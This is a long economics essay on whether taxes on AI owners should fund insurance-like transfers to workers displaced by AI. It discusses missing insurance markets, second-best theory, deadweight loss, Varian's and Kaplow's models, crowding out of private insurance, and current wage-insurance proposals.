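# Government transfers to people displaced by AI: the second-best welfare case, and whether explosive growth strengthens it

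## Missing insurance, second-best policy and the cost of a tax

Government transfers to people displaced by AI are payments to people who lose income to artificial intelligence, funded by taxes on those who gain. Displacement here means a fall in the share of total consumption that goes to people who live mainly from work. The largest gainers would be AI owners, meaning founders, early investors and others who hold private AI capital. Economists who study taxes and spending have long treated government benefits as a substitute for insurance that companies do not sell, worthwhile as long as the protection is worth more than the waste they cause. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, added the claim that AI might raise output so much that the waste would hardly matter.

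### What a worker can buy today

A worker earns $60,000 a year and thinks AI might permanently cut her pay to $30,000. What could she buy now that would pay out if that happened?

Unemployment benefit would cover little of it. Public schemes usually pay for six months to a year and often exclude freelancers and gig workers, according to AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss*. She might also keep a job at half the pay, in which case she would not count as unemployed.

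Private insurers have tried to sell job-loss cover and mostly failed. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, describes two attempts in the United States. PayCheck Guardian began selling in 2008 and stopped in 2009. IncomeAssure charged, by his rough calculation, more than 500% above the fair price. He blames adverse selection, because workers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, and those most at risk are the keenest to buy. Using a survey that asked employees over 50 how likely they were to lose their jobs, he estimated that an insurer would have to charge at least 70% above the fair price to break even, and probably more than 300%. Workers would pay a markup of only 16% to about 60%, depending on the method, so no market forms. His data concern ordinary job loss, but workers who see software taking over their tasks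 surely also know things about their own risk that an insurer doesn't.

*Artificial intelligence taken your job?* (Artemis) reports that a start-up called Singularity has announced insurance against losing a job to AI. It pays up to half of net pay for three, six or twelve months, but only if the worker has been laid off and the company's own index of AI displacement has passed a threshold. It does not cover pay cuts, and a year of half pay would replace little of a loss that lasts a career. People do seem to want this kind of insurance. *Young workers desire protection against job loss to AI* (Briah) reports a UK survey in which 63% of workers aged 18 to 34 said they would buy such a policy, though their answers did not commit them to buying one.

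She could instead buy shares in AI companies, which is easier than it was a year ago. Anthropic began trading in November 2026 as a $1.5 trillion company (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and set aside up to a fifth of the offering for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The offering was therefore about 5% of the company and the small investors' part at most about 1%, although anyone can now buy shares on the exchange. OpenAI is still private and expects to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Some of the eventual winners may be firms that do not exist yet, and nobody can buy shares in those.

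Her bigger problem is having enough money to invest. She would need $750,000 after the event to replace $30,000 a year at a 4% return. If AI shares rose fivefold in that event, she would have to hold $150,000 of them beforehand, which is two and a half times her salary. If they fell instead, she would bear the loss.

She lacks a cheap claim that pays only in the bad case. The economist Robin Hanson designed one in *robots took most jobs insurance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. His scheme splits each share of a global index fund into two tickets. The first becomes the share if labor force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, before a set date; otherwise the second does. Workers buy the first ticket, investors buy the second, and the two prices add up to the price of the share. This avoids Hendren's problem, because no worker knows more about national participation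 than the seller does. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that replaces only one year's wage. Cover for twenty years of lost pay would cost up to $6,000 a year, a tenth of our worker's salary. Hanson also admits that he has never persuaded anyone who tells him they worry about AI to set up the scheme.

Economists call markets complete when people can buy a claim like Hanson's ticket for every way the future might turn out. Our worker faces incomplete markets, where people cannot insure or trade away some risks at any price.

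### Why a harmful tax may help

In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster generalized a result that economists had repeatedly found in separate areas of economics. An economy with no market failures reaches its best outcome when it meets a list of conditions, such as prices that equal the cost of producing one more unit. They proved that if one condition fails and cannot be restored, meeting the others is, in general, no longer desirable. The best policy under such a constraint is called the second best, and it may include measures that would do harm in an economy without market failures.

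Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, retells Lipsey and Lancaster's example. A small country makes one good and imports two others, such as cars and petrol. It has a tariff on petrol that it cannot remove. Free trade in cars is then usually not the best policy, because the tariff makes people buy too little petrol. If people use cars and petrol together, the country should subsidize imported cars, which raises petrol purchases. If cars compete with both petrol and the home-made good, the best policy is a tariff on cars that is lower than the one on petrol.

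Lipsey counts missing markets among the failures that can make second-best reasoning apply, and he stresses that policy can soften a failure's effects even when the government did not cause it. If markets were complete, a worker would already have the insurance she wanted against being displaced by AI. A tax on AI owners would then discourage investment without insuring anyone, and only a wish for more equality could justify it. When that insurance is missing, the same tax can pay for a benefit that she receives if AI displaces her.

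The theorem does not by itself justify a tax, however, because it also applies to the tax, which enters an economy full of other distortions and may make some of them worse. Lipsey doubts that anyone could calculate a second-best optimum for a real economy, and he recommends limited improvements, judged case by case. The case for transfers therefore depends on how much the insurance is worth and how much the tax costs.

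### What a tax costs

Deadweight cost is what society loses when it taxes and transfers money, not counting the money transferred. Part of it is administration and waste, but the part economists have studied most comes from changes in people's behavior. Hines (2007), in *Excess Burden of Taxation*, describes the usual measure as the area of a triangle whose base is the amount of activity people give up because of the tax and whose height is the tax on each unit.

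Suppose the people of a town work 1,000 hours a week at $20 an hour, and each 10% cut in their take-home pay makes them work 5% less. A 10% tax takes $2 an hour, so they work 50 fewer hours. Employers valued each of those hours at $20, while the workers valued their free time at between $18 and $20, so the town loses an average of $1 for each hour not worked, or $50 a week. Higher rates give the following results.

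| Tax rate | Hours lost | Revenue | Deadweight cost | Deadweight cost per extra dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | $1,900 | $50 | 3 cents |
| 20% | 100 | $3,600 | $200 | 9 cents |
| 40% | 200 | $6,400 | $800 | 21 cents |

Doubling the tax rate doubles both the hours lost and the waste on each lost hour, so the total loss quadruples. Henderson (2025), in *deadweight loss from taxes is proportional to the square of the tax*, shows algebraically that the loss equals half the square of the tax, times the elasticity (how strongly people respond to price), times quantity over price. The rule is exact only for straight-line supply and demand. Chen assumes waste of the same form, in which the wasted share of each transferred dollar rises in proportion to the tax rate.

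Because the loss from a tax rises with the square of its rate, a very small insurance scheme that starts from nothing gives real protection and wastes almost nothing. Hendren observes that the first dollar of insurance brings a first-order gain, while the change in behavior it causes adds only a second-order cost. But governments already tax heavily, so the next dollar costs at least what the lower rows of the table suggest. Hines cites estimates for the United States as high as 75% of revenue. The cost also depends on what is taxed. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, separate the normal return, which investors need in order to invest, from rent, which is anything they earn above it. A tax on pure rent has no triangle because it doesn't change anyone's decision to invest.

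### How much waste is too much

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun proposed a way to weigh the benefit of redistribution against its cost, in a passage that The Incidental Economist's *Okun’s leaky-bucket experiment* reprints. He imagined taking $4,000 from each American family in the top 5%, whose after-tax income averaged $45,000, and sharing it among the bottom 20%, who averaged $5,000. With four poor families for each rich one, each poor family would get $1,000 if nothing were lost. But the money is carried in a leaky bucket, and the leak represents weaker incentives for rich and poor and the cost of running the scheme. Okun asked his readers how much leakage they would accept, and gave his own limit as 60%.

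The test behind the question is simple: move a dollar if what arrives is worth more to the receiver than the whole dollar was worth to the payer. To apply it, one needs to know how fast the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. Economists usually assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person who consumes c values an extra dollar in proportion to c^(−γ). The number γ is her risk aversion. At γ = 1, someone with twice the consumption values an extra dollar half as much; at γ = 4, one sixteenth as much. A transfer passes as long as

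leak < 1 − (receiver's consumption ÷ payer's consumption)^γ

which gives these limits:

| Receiver consumes, relative to payer | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| Half | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| One tenth | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

The choice of γ matters a great deal. Hendren illustrates his results with a γ of 2, and Chen's baseline is 4. In Okun's example, the richer families had nine times the income of the poorer ones, so his 60% limit on leakage implies a γ of only about 0.4. With γ = 1, he would have accepted leakage of up to 89%.

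The same test applies to the town's tax. Raising the rate from 20% to 40% costs taxpayers $1.21 for each extra dollar of revenue, a leak of about 18%. At γ = 1, that is acceptable if the receiver has half as much as the payer, but not if she has nine tenths as much. The tolerable leak also shrinks as money is transferred. If the worker has $30,000 and the payer has $60,000, up to half of the first dollar can be lost at γ = 1. By the time they have $40,000 and $50,000, the limit has fallen to 20%, and the higher tax has made the actual leak bigger. Transfers should stop when the actual leak reaches the limit. Because the limit depends only on the ratio between the two people's resources, it stays the same if both become ten times richer, which counts against any claim that growth by itself justifies more waste.

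Risk aversion describes how one person compares her own good and bad years. Using it in Okun's test, which compares two people, requires the ethical assumption that a dollar is worth the same to anyone with the same consumption. Someone who does not yet know whether she will be the worker or the owner does not need that assumption, because for her the test is an ordinary decision about insurance.

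### Three standards of improvement

People debating AI and transfers often switch between three meanings of "better". A change is a Pareto improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. It is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. By the third standard, a change is better if the sum of everyone's welfare rises.

Suppose AI cuts our worker's income from $60,000 to $30,000 and raises an owner's from $120,000 to $240,000. The change fails the Pareto standard because the worker is worse off, but it passes Kaldor-Hicks because the owner could give the worker $30,000 and still be $90,000 ahead. At γ = 1, total welfare stays the same, because the worker's welfare loss equals the owner's gain. At any higher γ, it falls. When Chen calls AI development "socially efficient", he means that it passes Kaldor-Hicks, which it can do even if the worker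 is ruined.

If the government now taxes the owner $60,000 and half of that is lost along the way, the worker is back at $60,000 and the owner has $180,000. Neither is worse off than before AI. But compared with AI and no transfer, the owner has lost $60,000 and the worker has gained only $30,000, so the transfer fails both Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks. Any transfer between two people that loses money along the way fails Kaldor-Hicks when judged alone after the event, because the receiver gains fewer dollars than the payer gives up. Its defenders must either judge it by total welfare or argue that both sides might have agreed to it before they knew who would win, though a founder who already holds the shares has less reason to agree.

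### Two meanings of "singularity"

Writers on AI use "singularity" to mean two things. One is a sudden, very large jump in output, after which growth returns to normal. In Chen's model of this jump, total consumption rises by a fixed factor while ordinary households' share of it falls. Growth theorists also use the word for growth that keeps accelerating. If an economy grows at 2% a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to its output, its output doubles in 25 years, doubles again in the next 12.5, and in theory becomes infinite after 50. The arguments about transfers rely on the jump, and acceleration matters mainly for judging how large a jump is plausible.

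There are four positions on what to do for the displaced worker. Defenders of transfers want the state to provide the insurance she cannot buy, and Chen's argument about explosive growth extends theirs. Skeptics reply that whatever stops private insurers from providing it will stop the government too. A third group would spread ownership of AI before the gains arrive, so that she shares in them and doesn't need compensation. A fourth would slow or tax automation where compensation is likely to fall short. The four groups disagree about whether a government has information or powers that a market lacks, how much is lost when it taxes AI income, whether growth makes that loss easier to bear, and whether AI owners would still pay once they had the gains.

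## The case for transfers as insurance that markets do not sell

Defenders of transfers build on the work of Hal Varian, who showed in 1980 that an income tax can insure people against bad luck. Hans-Werner Sinn, in *A Theory of the Welfare State*, regards this insurance as the welfare state's main economic advantage and complains that economists have neglected it while studying how benefits weaken incentives.

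### Varian's model

The people in Varian's model start out identical. Each decides how much effort to put into earning, and luck then raises some incomes and lowers others. The government can see what people earned but not how hard they tried, so it cannot tell an idle person from an unlucky one. It taxes everyone's income at the same rate and divides the revenue equally among them.

Suppose a worker earning $60,000 has a one-in-three chance of seeing her pay fall to $30,000, and everyone in her country faces the same risk independently. Average income is then $50,000. A 30% tax collects an average of $15,000 per person, which is paid back equally to everyone. An unlucky worker ends up with $36,000 and a lucky one with $57,000. The average is still $50,000, but the gap between them has shrunk from $30,000 to $21,000. Anyone who dislikes risk would vote for this tax before knowing her luck,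 so it is a Pareto improvement at that point, even though the lucky end up with less than they would have without it.

The tax also weakens incentives. A worker keeps only $70 of each extra $100 earned, so people make less effort and average earnings fall. A 100% tax would remove the risk entirely, but also any reason to earn. The best rate lies between zero and 100%.

Varian assumes that private insurance is unavailable. Louis Kaplow challenges this assumption in *A Note on Taxation as Social Insurance for Uncertain Labor Income*.

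### How high the tax should be

A simplified version of the model gives a formula for the best rate. Let v be the relative spread of incomes, meaning their standard deviation divided by their average. A person with risk aversion γ would give up roughly ½γv² of her average income to be rid of the risk. A tax at rate t with an equal rebate shrinks the spread to (1 − t)v. The deadweight cost is the usual triangle, ½et², where e is the elasticity of the tax base: at e = 0.4, people who keep 10% less of each dollar earn 4% less. As a share of average income,

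total cost = ½γ(1 − t)²v² + ½et²

Raising t slightly lowers the cost of risk by γ(1 − t)v² and adds et of waste. The best rate is the one at which these are equal:

t = γv² ÷ (γv² + e)

With Chen's γ of 4, v = 0.3 and e = 0.4, the best tax rate is 0.36 ÷ 0.76, or about 47%. Without the tax, risk costs people the equivalent of 18% of their income. At the best rate, the remaining risk costs 5% and the waste 4.5%, so people are better off by about 8.5% of their income. In the next table, e stays at 0.4 while γ and v vary.

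| Relative spread of income (v) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 56% | 71% |

If pay has a one-in-three chance of halving, v is about 0.28. At γ = 4, the best tax for our worker's country is therefore 44%. That would leave her with about $38,900 if her pay halves and $55,600 if it doesn't, before counting the fall in effort.

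The formula is only approximate for risks this large. It values the untaxed risk at $8,000 per worker, while an exact calculation with the same γ gives about $9,800, so the formula somewhat understates the value of insurance. But it also assumes there are no other taxes. If the government already takes 30% of income for schools, defense and so on, and returns none of it in cash, the same reasoning supports an insurance tax of only about 26%, because each further point of tax wastes more.

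### Saving and differences in ability

Much lower rates are possible too. In *Optimal Taxation in a Stochastic Economy*, Diamond, Helms and Mirrlees calculated the best taxes for an imaginary economy in which people live for two periods and have a one-in-three chance of being unable to work in the second. The government cannot check who is unable to work. The best tax rates were 4% in the first period and 17% in the second. These taxes produced gains worth only about half a percent of output, compared with 3.5% for perfect insurance.

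Their assumptions explain much of the difference. They used a γ of 1 and preferences that make people swap work for leisure more readily than the three economists themselves thought plausible. People in their model also saved heavily against bad luck, and total savings fell by a third when insurance was perfect. Measured against lifetime earnings, the risk in their example has a v of only about 0.16, and at γ = 1 and e = 0.4 the simple formula gives a rate of 6%. A worker who permanently loses half her pay at 35 has had less time to save and has more to lose. The three economists also found that a pension paid only to people who stop working does noticeably better than a flat tax with an equal rebate. That favors aiming money at displaced workers over sending everyone the same check, if the government can identify who has been displaced.

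Real workers also differ in skill before luck strikes, and a nurse and a translator already know that they face different risks from AI. Jonathan Eaton and Harvey Rosen studied part of this problem in 1980 by simulating an economy with two levels of ability and uncertain earnings. In their simulations, added risk sometimes raised the best tax rate and sometimes lowered it, depending on factors such as risk aversion. One reason may be that people who face risk work and save more as a precaution, and a tax that reduces their risk also removes some of that effort.

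Boadway and Sato (2011), in *Optimal Income Taxation with Uncertain Earnings*, combined the two problems in one model, with taxes that can vary freely with income. When everyone has the same ability, their condition for the best tax becomes

λ ÷ u′(c) = 1 + θh

Here u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes c, and λ is the value of a dollar to the government. h measures how strongly an income indicates high effort, and θ measures how much the incentive problem matters. Since u′(c) falls as people consume more, the condition implies that consumption should rise with income only to the extent that higher income is evidence of more effort. If two incomes are equally strong evidence of effort, the people earning them should consume the same amount, so the government should tax away the whole difference between the incomes.

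This seems to support heavy taxes on AI windfalls. A founder whose stake grows a hundredfold in a singularity did not work a hundred times harder. But she may have started the company for the chance of a vast fortune, so her windfall is still some evidence of effort. Strawczynski (1998), in *Social insurance and the optimum piecewise linear income tax*, found that when luck explains incomes, the upper of two tax brackets should have the higher rate, and his rates were higher than Varian's. Boadway and Sato's review of the field is more guarded, because insurance favors rates that rise with income, incentives work against them, and economists have no general reason to expect one effect to outweigh the other.

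When ability varies, Boadway and Sato add an equity term, which raises the consumption of people on low incomes if the government gives extra weight to the less able. A further term allows for incentives that differ between people on the same income. The government can't distinguish an able person who was unlucky from a less able one who was lucky, so it treats them alike. Every payment to a displaced worker is therefore partly insurance against bad luck that might have struck the payer, and partly help for someone whose prospects were worse from the start.

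### How missing insurance distorts prices

Varian's tax replaces the missing insurance. Other economists have studied the damage that missing insurance does in existing markets. A market outcome is constrained inefficient if a government could make everyone better off without creating the missing markets. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved that economies with incomplete markets or imperfect information are generally constrained inefficient, and that some set of taxes and subsidies would reduce the inefficiency. That same year John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that this inefficiency is almost universal when asset markets are incomplete and people trade several goods, even if the government can only rearrange people's holdings of existing assets in advance and then let markets run.

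The damage comes through prices. If AI displaces a hundred workers in a town and they all have to sell their homes, each sale might lower the price the other 99 sellers get by $100. Together they lose $9,900, which the buyers gain. With complete markets this would not matter, because buyers and sellers would already have traded insurance until both placed the same value on an extra dollar in that event, relative to a dollar today. Without insurance, the sellers need the $9,900 much more than the buyers do. If the town had limited mortgages beforehand, fewer workers would have to sell, and they would gain enough to compensate the buyers in advance. No worker would borrow less for this reason on her own, because her sale barely changes the price she herself receives.

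These theorems are often less useful to defenders of transfers than they look. They show that some improvement exists, but a government would have to know how each group would respond and how prices would move to find it. The improvement also may not be a transfer. In the town it is a limit on mortgages, and Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi use similar reasoning to argue for slowing automation.

In 1975, Oliver Hart constructed an economy in which opening one more market makes everyone worse off because others are still missing. David Newbery and Joseph Stiglitz later published a more concrete example. Two regions grow the same crop, and the harvest fails in one whenever it succeeds in the other. Without trade, a bad harvest raises the local price, which keeps farmers' incomes steady. Trade between the regions steadies the price instead, so a farmer whose crop fails earns very little. Farmers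 respond by switching to a safer crop, the risky one becomes scarcer, and consumers can end up worse off along with the farmers. A market in Hanson's tickets, which pay workers if labor force participation collapses, could likewise do harm through its effect on other prices. But Hart showed only that such harm is possible, which is a reason to examine a scheme's side effects, not to expect bad ones.

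In 2012 Julio Dávila, Jay Hong, Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull examined whether people who cannot insure their wages save too much or too little. They considered a planner who can change how much each person saves but cannot tax or pay benefits. More saving creates more capital, which raises wages and lowers the return on capital. Higher wages help the poor, who live mainly from work, but they also enlarge the risky part of people's incomes. When wealth was distributed roughly as it is in reality, the help to the poor outweighed the added risk, and the market economy had far too little capital. The result depends on capital making workers more productive. If AI capital replaces workers and lowers their wages, the same reasoning would favor having less of it.

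### Losses that strike workers as a group

Whether a tax like Varian's would help with AI depends above all on whether the losses come separately or together. Consider 1,000 workers who each have a one-in-ten chance of losing $30,000. If each pays $3,000 into a fund, the fund holds $3 million. About 100 will claim, and in 19 cases out of 20 the claims will total between $2.4 million and $3.6 million, so a small reserve makes the fund safe. Now suppose there is instead a one-in-ten chance that all 1,000 lose $30,000 at once. Each worker faces the same odds as before, but if the loss happens, the fund owes $30 million and has only $3 million.

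A standard formula covers the cases in between. If n workers have losses with spread σ, and the correlation between any two workers' losses is ρ, then

spread of the average loss = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If workers' losses are uncorrelated, a pool of 10,000 workers reduces the spread of losses each one faces to 1% of what it would be alone. With a correlation of only 0.1, the spread stays at about 32% or more, however many workers join.

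Varian's tax provides no insurance in the extreme case where AI cuts every worker's pay equally. If everyone's pay halves to $30,000, a 44% tax takes $13,333 from each worker and returns the same amount. Diamond and colleagues explicitly assume no aggregate risk, meaning risk that affects everyone together. Boadway and Sato also assume it away, by making each worker's luck independent in a very large population. Their results therefore apply to AI only to the extent that it displaces some workers and spares others.

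Recessions also hit many workers at once, and governments respond by borrowing during the slump and repaying afterwards. They can't do this when displacement is permanent, because the wages that would have repaid the debt do not come back. The money has to come from people whose incomes AI raises, mainly owners of capital.

In principle, workers and AI owners are ideal partners to insure each other, since the event that makes workers poorer makes owners richer. Suppose an AI breakthrough has a 10% chance of halving a worker's consumption from $60,000 to $30,000 and doubling an owner's from $120,000 to $240,000, and both have a γ of 1. The worker pays the owner a premium if the breakthrough does not happen and receives money if it does. The worker would pay up to 22 cents for each dollar of coverage. The owner would accept as little as 6 cents, because the owner pays out only when rich. Any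 premium between 6 and 22 cents benefits both.

The contract can be worthwhile even with a lot of waste. If half of each dollar were lost on its way to the worker, she would still pay 11 cents, and some bargain is possible until 75% of the first dollar is lost. Okun's test, which compares the two people after the event and ignores premiums, would allow a loss of up to 87.5% at the same γ. This limit is higher because the owner was already twice as rich as the worker before AI arrived, and Okun's test includes the benefit of narrowing that earlier gap. The insurance contract only protects against the new loss.

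Disagreement about the odds can prevent the bargain. If the owner thinks the breakthrough has a 50% chance, she will want at least 50 cents for each dollar promised. A worker who puts the chance at 10% will offer no more than 22 cents. Founders of AI companies probably expect larger and earlier breakthroughs than most workers do, so they would ask for high premiums.

No such contract is in force. If a government taxes AI owners after the breakthrough, it takes their money without having paid them to bear the risk, which is more redistribution than insurance. The tax may still be right, but its defenders then have to judge it by total welfare.

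A government could make the policy more like insurance by passing a law now that raises taxes on AI capital only if workers' share of income falls below a set level, and cuts those taxes slightly until then. Workers would pay the premium in the meantime through slightly higher taxes or lower benefits. The post on Overcoming Bias suggests a market version, in which technology firms buy claims for their employees and cities buy them for their residents. The claims would pay out if the event occurred. The post also warns regions against planning to tax some residents to support the rest, since the whole region might lose its income.

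The lack of a premium matters less for people who are still children. In *Social Insurance, Incentives, and Risk Taking*, Sinn argues that parents can see redistributive taxes as insurance for their children, which no company could offer because private insurance comes too late in life. He estimates that 85% of social insurance covers risks that people could not have insured privately. A child born in 2026 might become an AI owner or a displaced worker, and a tax that applies either way protects her without a separate premium. Sinn also expects insured people to take more risks, which can raise incomes but also make them more unequal. For example, young workers might train for well-paid jobs that AI could soon take over.

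### Current proposals

Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has for years promoted a form of this insurance called wage insurance. It pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a new job at lower pay, a loss that unemployment benefits do not cover. Litan (2016), in *Wage insurance*, presented it as a way to help the middle class that both American parties might support. President Obama proposed a version that year that would have replaced half of lost wages, up to $10,000 over two years, for people whose new jobs paid less than $50,000. Our worker would lose $60,000 over those two years and would have received $10,000, a sixth of her loss.

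Litan returned to the problem in October 2026 with *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which sets out a strategy to protect workers from disruption by AI and estimates what it would cost.

In October 2026, four Democrats introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and set a minimum share of wages for those benefits to replace. It also includes an allowance for jobseekers and "transition wages" for people who retrain. An explicit trigger would allow benefits to last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

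Because the trigger would be law before the losses arrive, workers could count on it as they could on an insurance policy. But the unemployment rate is the wrong measure for many of them. It can stay below 8.5% while wages fall if displaced people take worse jobs or stop looking for work. Even when the trigger works, the benefit ends after a year, long before our worker's loss does.

Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan Preparing Americans for the Next Great Labor Shock* goes further and would replace the patchwork of state schemes with a national one that pays for longer during disruptions. It would also change how the system taxes employers. This matters because some programs charge employers more after layoffs but often cap the increase, so a company that replaces most of its staff may not bear the full cost, as AI Frontiers points out.

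All these plans build on a system meant for other purposes. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that unemployment insurance was designed to replace income temporarily and support spending in downturns, not to carry an economy through a lasting change in the kinds of work available. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, would therefore prepare two kinds of support: insurance that replaces lost income and helps people move to new jobs if AI causes only a short rise in unemployment, and an income guarantee if joblessness is widespread and persistent.

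Marinescu adds that research generally finds only limited effects of generous support on work, and that discouraging work matters less when there are few jobs to take. In the simple formula, this would mean a lower e. At γ = 4 and v = 0.3, cutting e from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the best tax from 47% to 64%. But e also includes the response of the people who pay the tax, and a shortage of jobs does nothing to stop an AI owner from investing less or moving her company abroad.

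## The case against: the state can insure no better than the market

Defenders of transfers start from the fact that nobody sells our worker the insurance she needs. Skeptics reply that whatever stops private insurers from selling it may also stop the state. A common explanation is moral hazard, which means that people with insurance take less care to avoid a loss or to recover from one. Varian's model includes this problem but leaves out private insurers. Louis Kaplow objects, in *A Note on Taxation as Social Insurance for Uncertain Labor Income*, that if moral hazard keeps private insurers from offering full cover, government insurance doesn't cure it. A tax that evens out incomes weakens effort just as a private policy would. Economists therefore can't tell whether the tax helps until they add private insurers to the model.

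### Kaplow's argument

*Incentives and Government Relief for Risk* (Kaplow 1989) examines the argument for government relief in general, from flood aid to help for workers who lose out to foreign trade. In its model, people can spend money to make a loss less likely and can buy private insurance at a fair price. The state pays relief to anyone who suffers the loss and taxes everyone equally to fund it.

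He first assumes that insurers can see how careful people are. Suppose a worker has a 30% chance of losing $30,000, and a $4,000 training course would cut the chance to 10%. The course prevents $6,000 of expected losses, so it is worth taking. Full private cover costs $9,000 without the course and $3,000 with it, so she enrolls. Now suppose the state promises $15,000 to anyone who suffers the loss. She needs private cover only for the other $15,000, which costs $4,500 without the course and $1,500 with it. The course would now save her only $3,000 in premiums, so she skips it. If everyone does the same, she pays $4,500 in premiums and $4,500 in tax. Without relief, she would have paid $7,000 for the course and full cover. She is fully insured in both cases, so relief leaves her $2,000 worse off.

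More often, insurers cannot see how careful people are, so they sell only partial cover to leave customers with something to lose. Kaplow shows that the market can match anything the state does even in this situation, where Varian's tax looks useful. If the state pays $10,000 and the worker buys $8,000 of private cover, an insurer could have sold her $18,000 for the same total cost. She would have had just as much left to lose, so she would have taken just as much care.

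Relief also leads her to buy too much cover. Suppose a little more insurance would make her less careful, raising the chance of a loss by one percentage point. Expected payouts on the existing $18,000 then rise by $180, but her premium reflects only $80 of that because taxpayers pay the other $100. She therefore buys cover she would have refused at its full cost. The best amount of relief in the model is therefore zero. In a later book on taxation, Kaplow adds that countries with large income taxes might even have reason to tax or restrict private insurance against low income.

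He acknowledges that his proof depends on a working private insurance market. Government relief may help if insurers face high administrative costs, if high-risk people are more likely to buy insurance, or if people underestimate their risk. Even then, he would often prefer compulsory insurance with premiums that vary with risk, because a high premium would discourage someone from building on a flood plain. His proof does not affect the ordinary case for taxing the rich to help the poor.

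Moral hazard alone also cannot explain the complete absence of an insurance market. Hendren, following Steven Shavell, points out that moral hazard can shrink a market but cannot eliminate it without another factor, such as fixed costs, because a very small policy hardly changes anyone's behavior.

Arnott and Stiglitz show in *The Welfare Economics of Moral Hazard* that competitive markets with moral hazard are constrained inefficient except in certain limiting cases. A government that knows no more than the insurers could therefore improve on the market's outcome, for example by subsidizing the training course. Kaplow accepts that his result does not rule out such subsidies. However, the case for subsidizing training does little to justify cash transfers.

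Sinn (1994), in *A Theory of the Welfare State*, replies that tax authorities have powers to monitor people and enforce payment that nobody would give to a private company. These powers help a government find out what people earn but reveal much less about how hard a displaced worker is looking for a job, the subject of Kaplow's objection.

### How a transfer can reduce total insurance

Public insurance can also displace private insurance. Suppose an insurer covers $20,000 of a possible $30,000 loss and leaves the customer to bear the other $10,000 so that she stays careful. If the state adds $8,000 of cover, the insurer can cut its own to $12,000 to keep her share at $10,000. Her total cover is then unchanged.

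Mikhail Golosov and Aleh Tsyvinski argued in 2007 that public insurance can crowd out private insurance completely. Chetty and Saez (2008), in *Optimal Taxation and Social Insurance with Endogenous Private Insurance*, trace this result to the assumption that the government directly controls people's final consumption. Under ordinary taxes, crowding out is usually partial. If private insurance was already at the right level, this is worse than complete crowding out, because people end up with too much insurance and make too little effort, and any positive tax lowers welfare.

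The two economists used differences in unemployment benefits between American states to measure crowding out. They estimate that a 10% rise in benefits reduces severance pay, a form of private insurance against job loss, by about 7%. They also show how to correct the best tax rate. If private insurance removes a share t of income differences and a tax removes a share τ of what remains, the two together remove a share m, where

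1 − m = (1 − t)(1 − τ)

The usual formulas give the best total share of income differences to remove, and the state should supply only what private insurance does not. In the simplified version of Varian's model, the best tax rate was 47% at γ = 4. If private insurance already removes a fifth of income differences, the best rate falls to 34%. In health care, ignoring private insurance overstates the gain from expanding public cover more than a hundredfold.

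For a worker facing a permanent pay cut, t is probably small, because she can buy almost no insurance against it. Her employer may insure her a little by paying good and bad performers more equally than their output justifies. Doligalski, Ndiaye and Werquin (2020) found that when firms use performance pay, tax policy hardly changes the risk in workers' earnings, and a government that ignores how this private insurance responds still sets taxes close to the best level.

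Help from friends and family is more fragile because no court enforces it. Suppose two friends cannot save, and each year chance decides which of them earns $60,000 and which earns $30,000. The higher earner gives the other $15,000, so both always live on $45,000. She pays because refusing would end the arrangement, and she may need it next year. With γ = 1 and a one-in-six chance each year that they lose touch even if both keep their promise, she is only slightly better off paying than refusing.

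Now the state takes $6,000 from whichever friend has the good year and gives it to the other. Because losing a friend's help is now less frightening, the lucky friend will give at most about $3,000 on top of that. The public transfer has cut total insurance from $15,000 to $9,000, so the unlucky friend lives on $39,000 instead of $45,000. The state would have to transfer $15,000 to restore what the friends had before.

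In a 2011 paper, Dirk Krueger and Fabrizio Perri concluded that public insurance helps when private markets are missing, but can do harm when private arrangements exist and people are free to leave them. In 2000, Orazio Attanasio and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull had studied a case closer to AI, in which a shock hits a whole village. They found that public insurance against such a shock can weaken the help villagers give each other after individual misfortunes, and can leave them worse off overall.

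The harm depends on how much private help there is to lose. Hendren finds that American households cut their food spending by 7% to 8% when the main earner becomes unemployed, and that this spending does not recover in the following years. Relatives and savings evidently don't fully protect households even from ordinary job losses. They would protect them less after a general AI shock, since friends and relatives often work in the same town or trade and might lose income together. Chetty and Saez add that relatives can often see whether someone is really looking for work. Their help therefore creates little moral hazard and calls for no special correction to the tax formulas, although it does reduce the need for public benefits.

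### What Hendren's evidence shows

Hendren's study is the best evidence on why private unemployment insurance is missing. It uses 26,640 survey interviews with employees over 50, conducted from 1992 to 2013. Employees estimated their chance of losing their job, and later interviews recorded who had lost one. About 3.1% lost their jobs involuntarily within a year. The figure was 1.9% among those who had put their chance at zero, and it rose steadily with the chance people gave. The pattern held among people of similar age, pay, occupation, industry and time in the job, which is roughly what an insurer could check.

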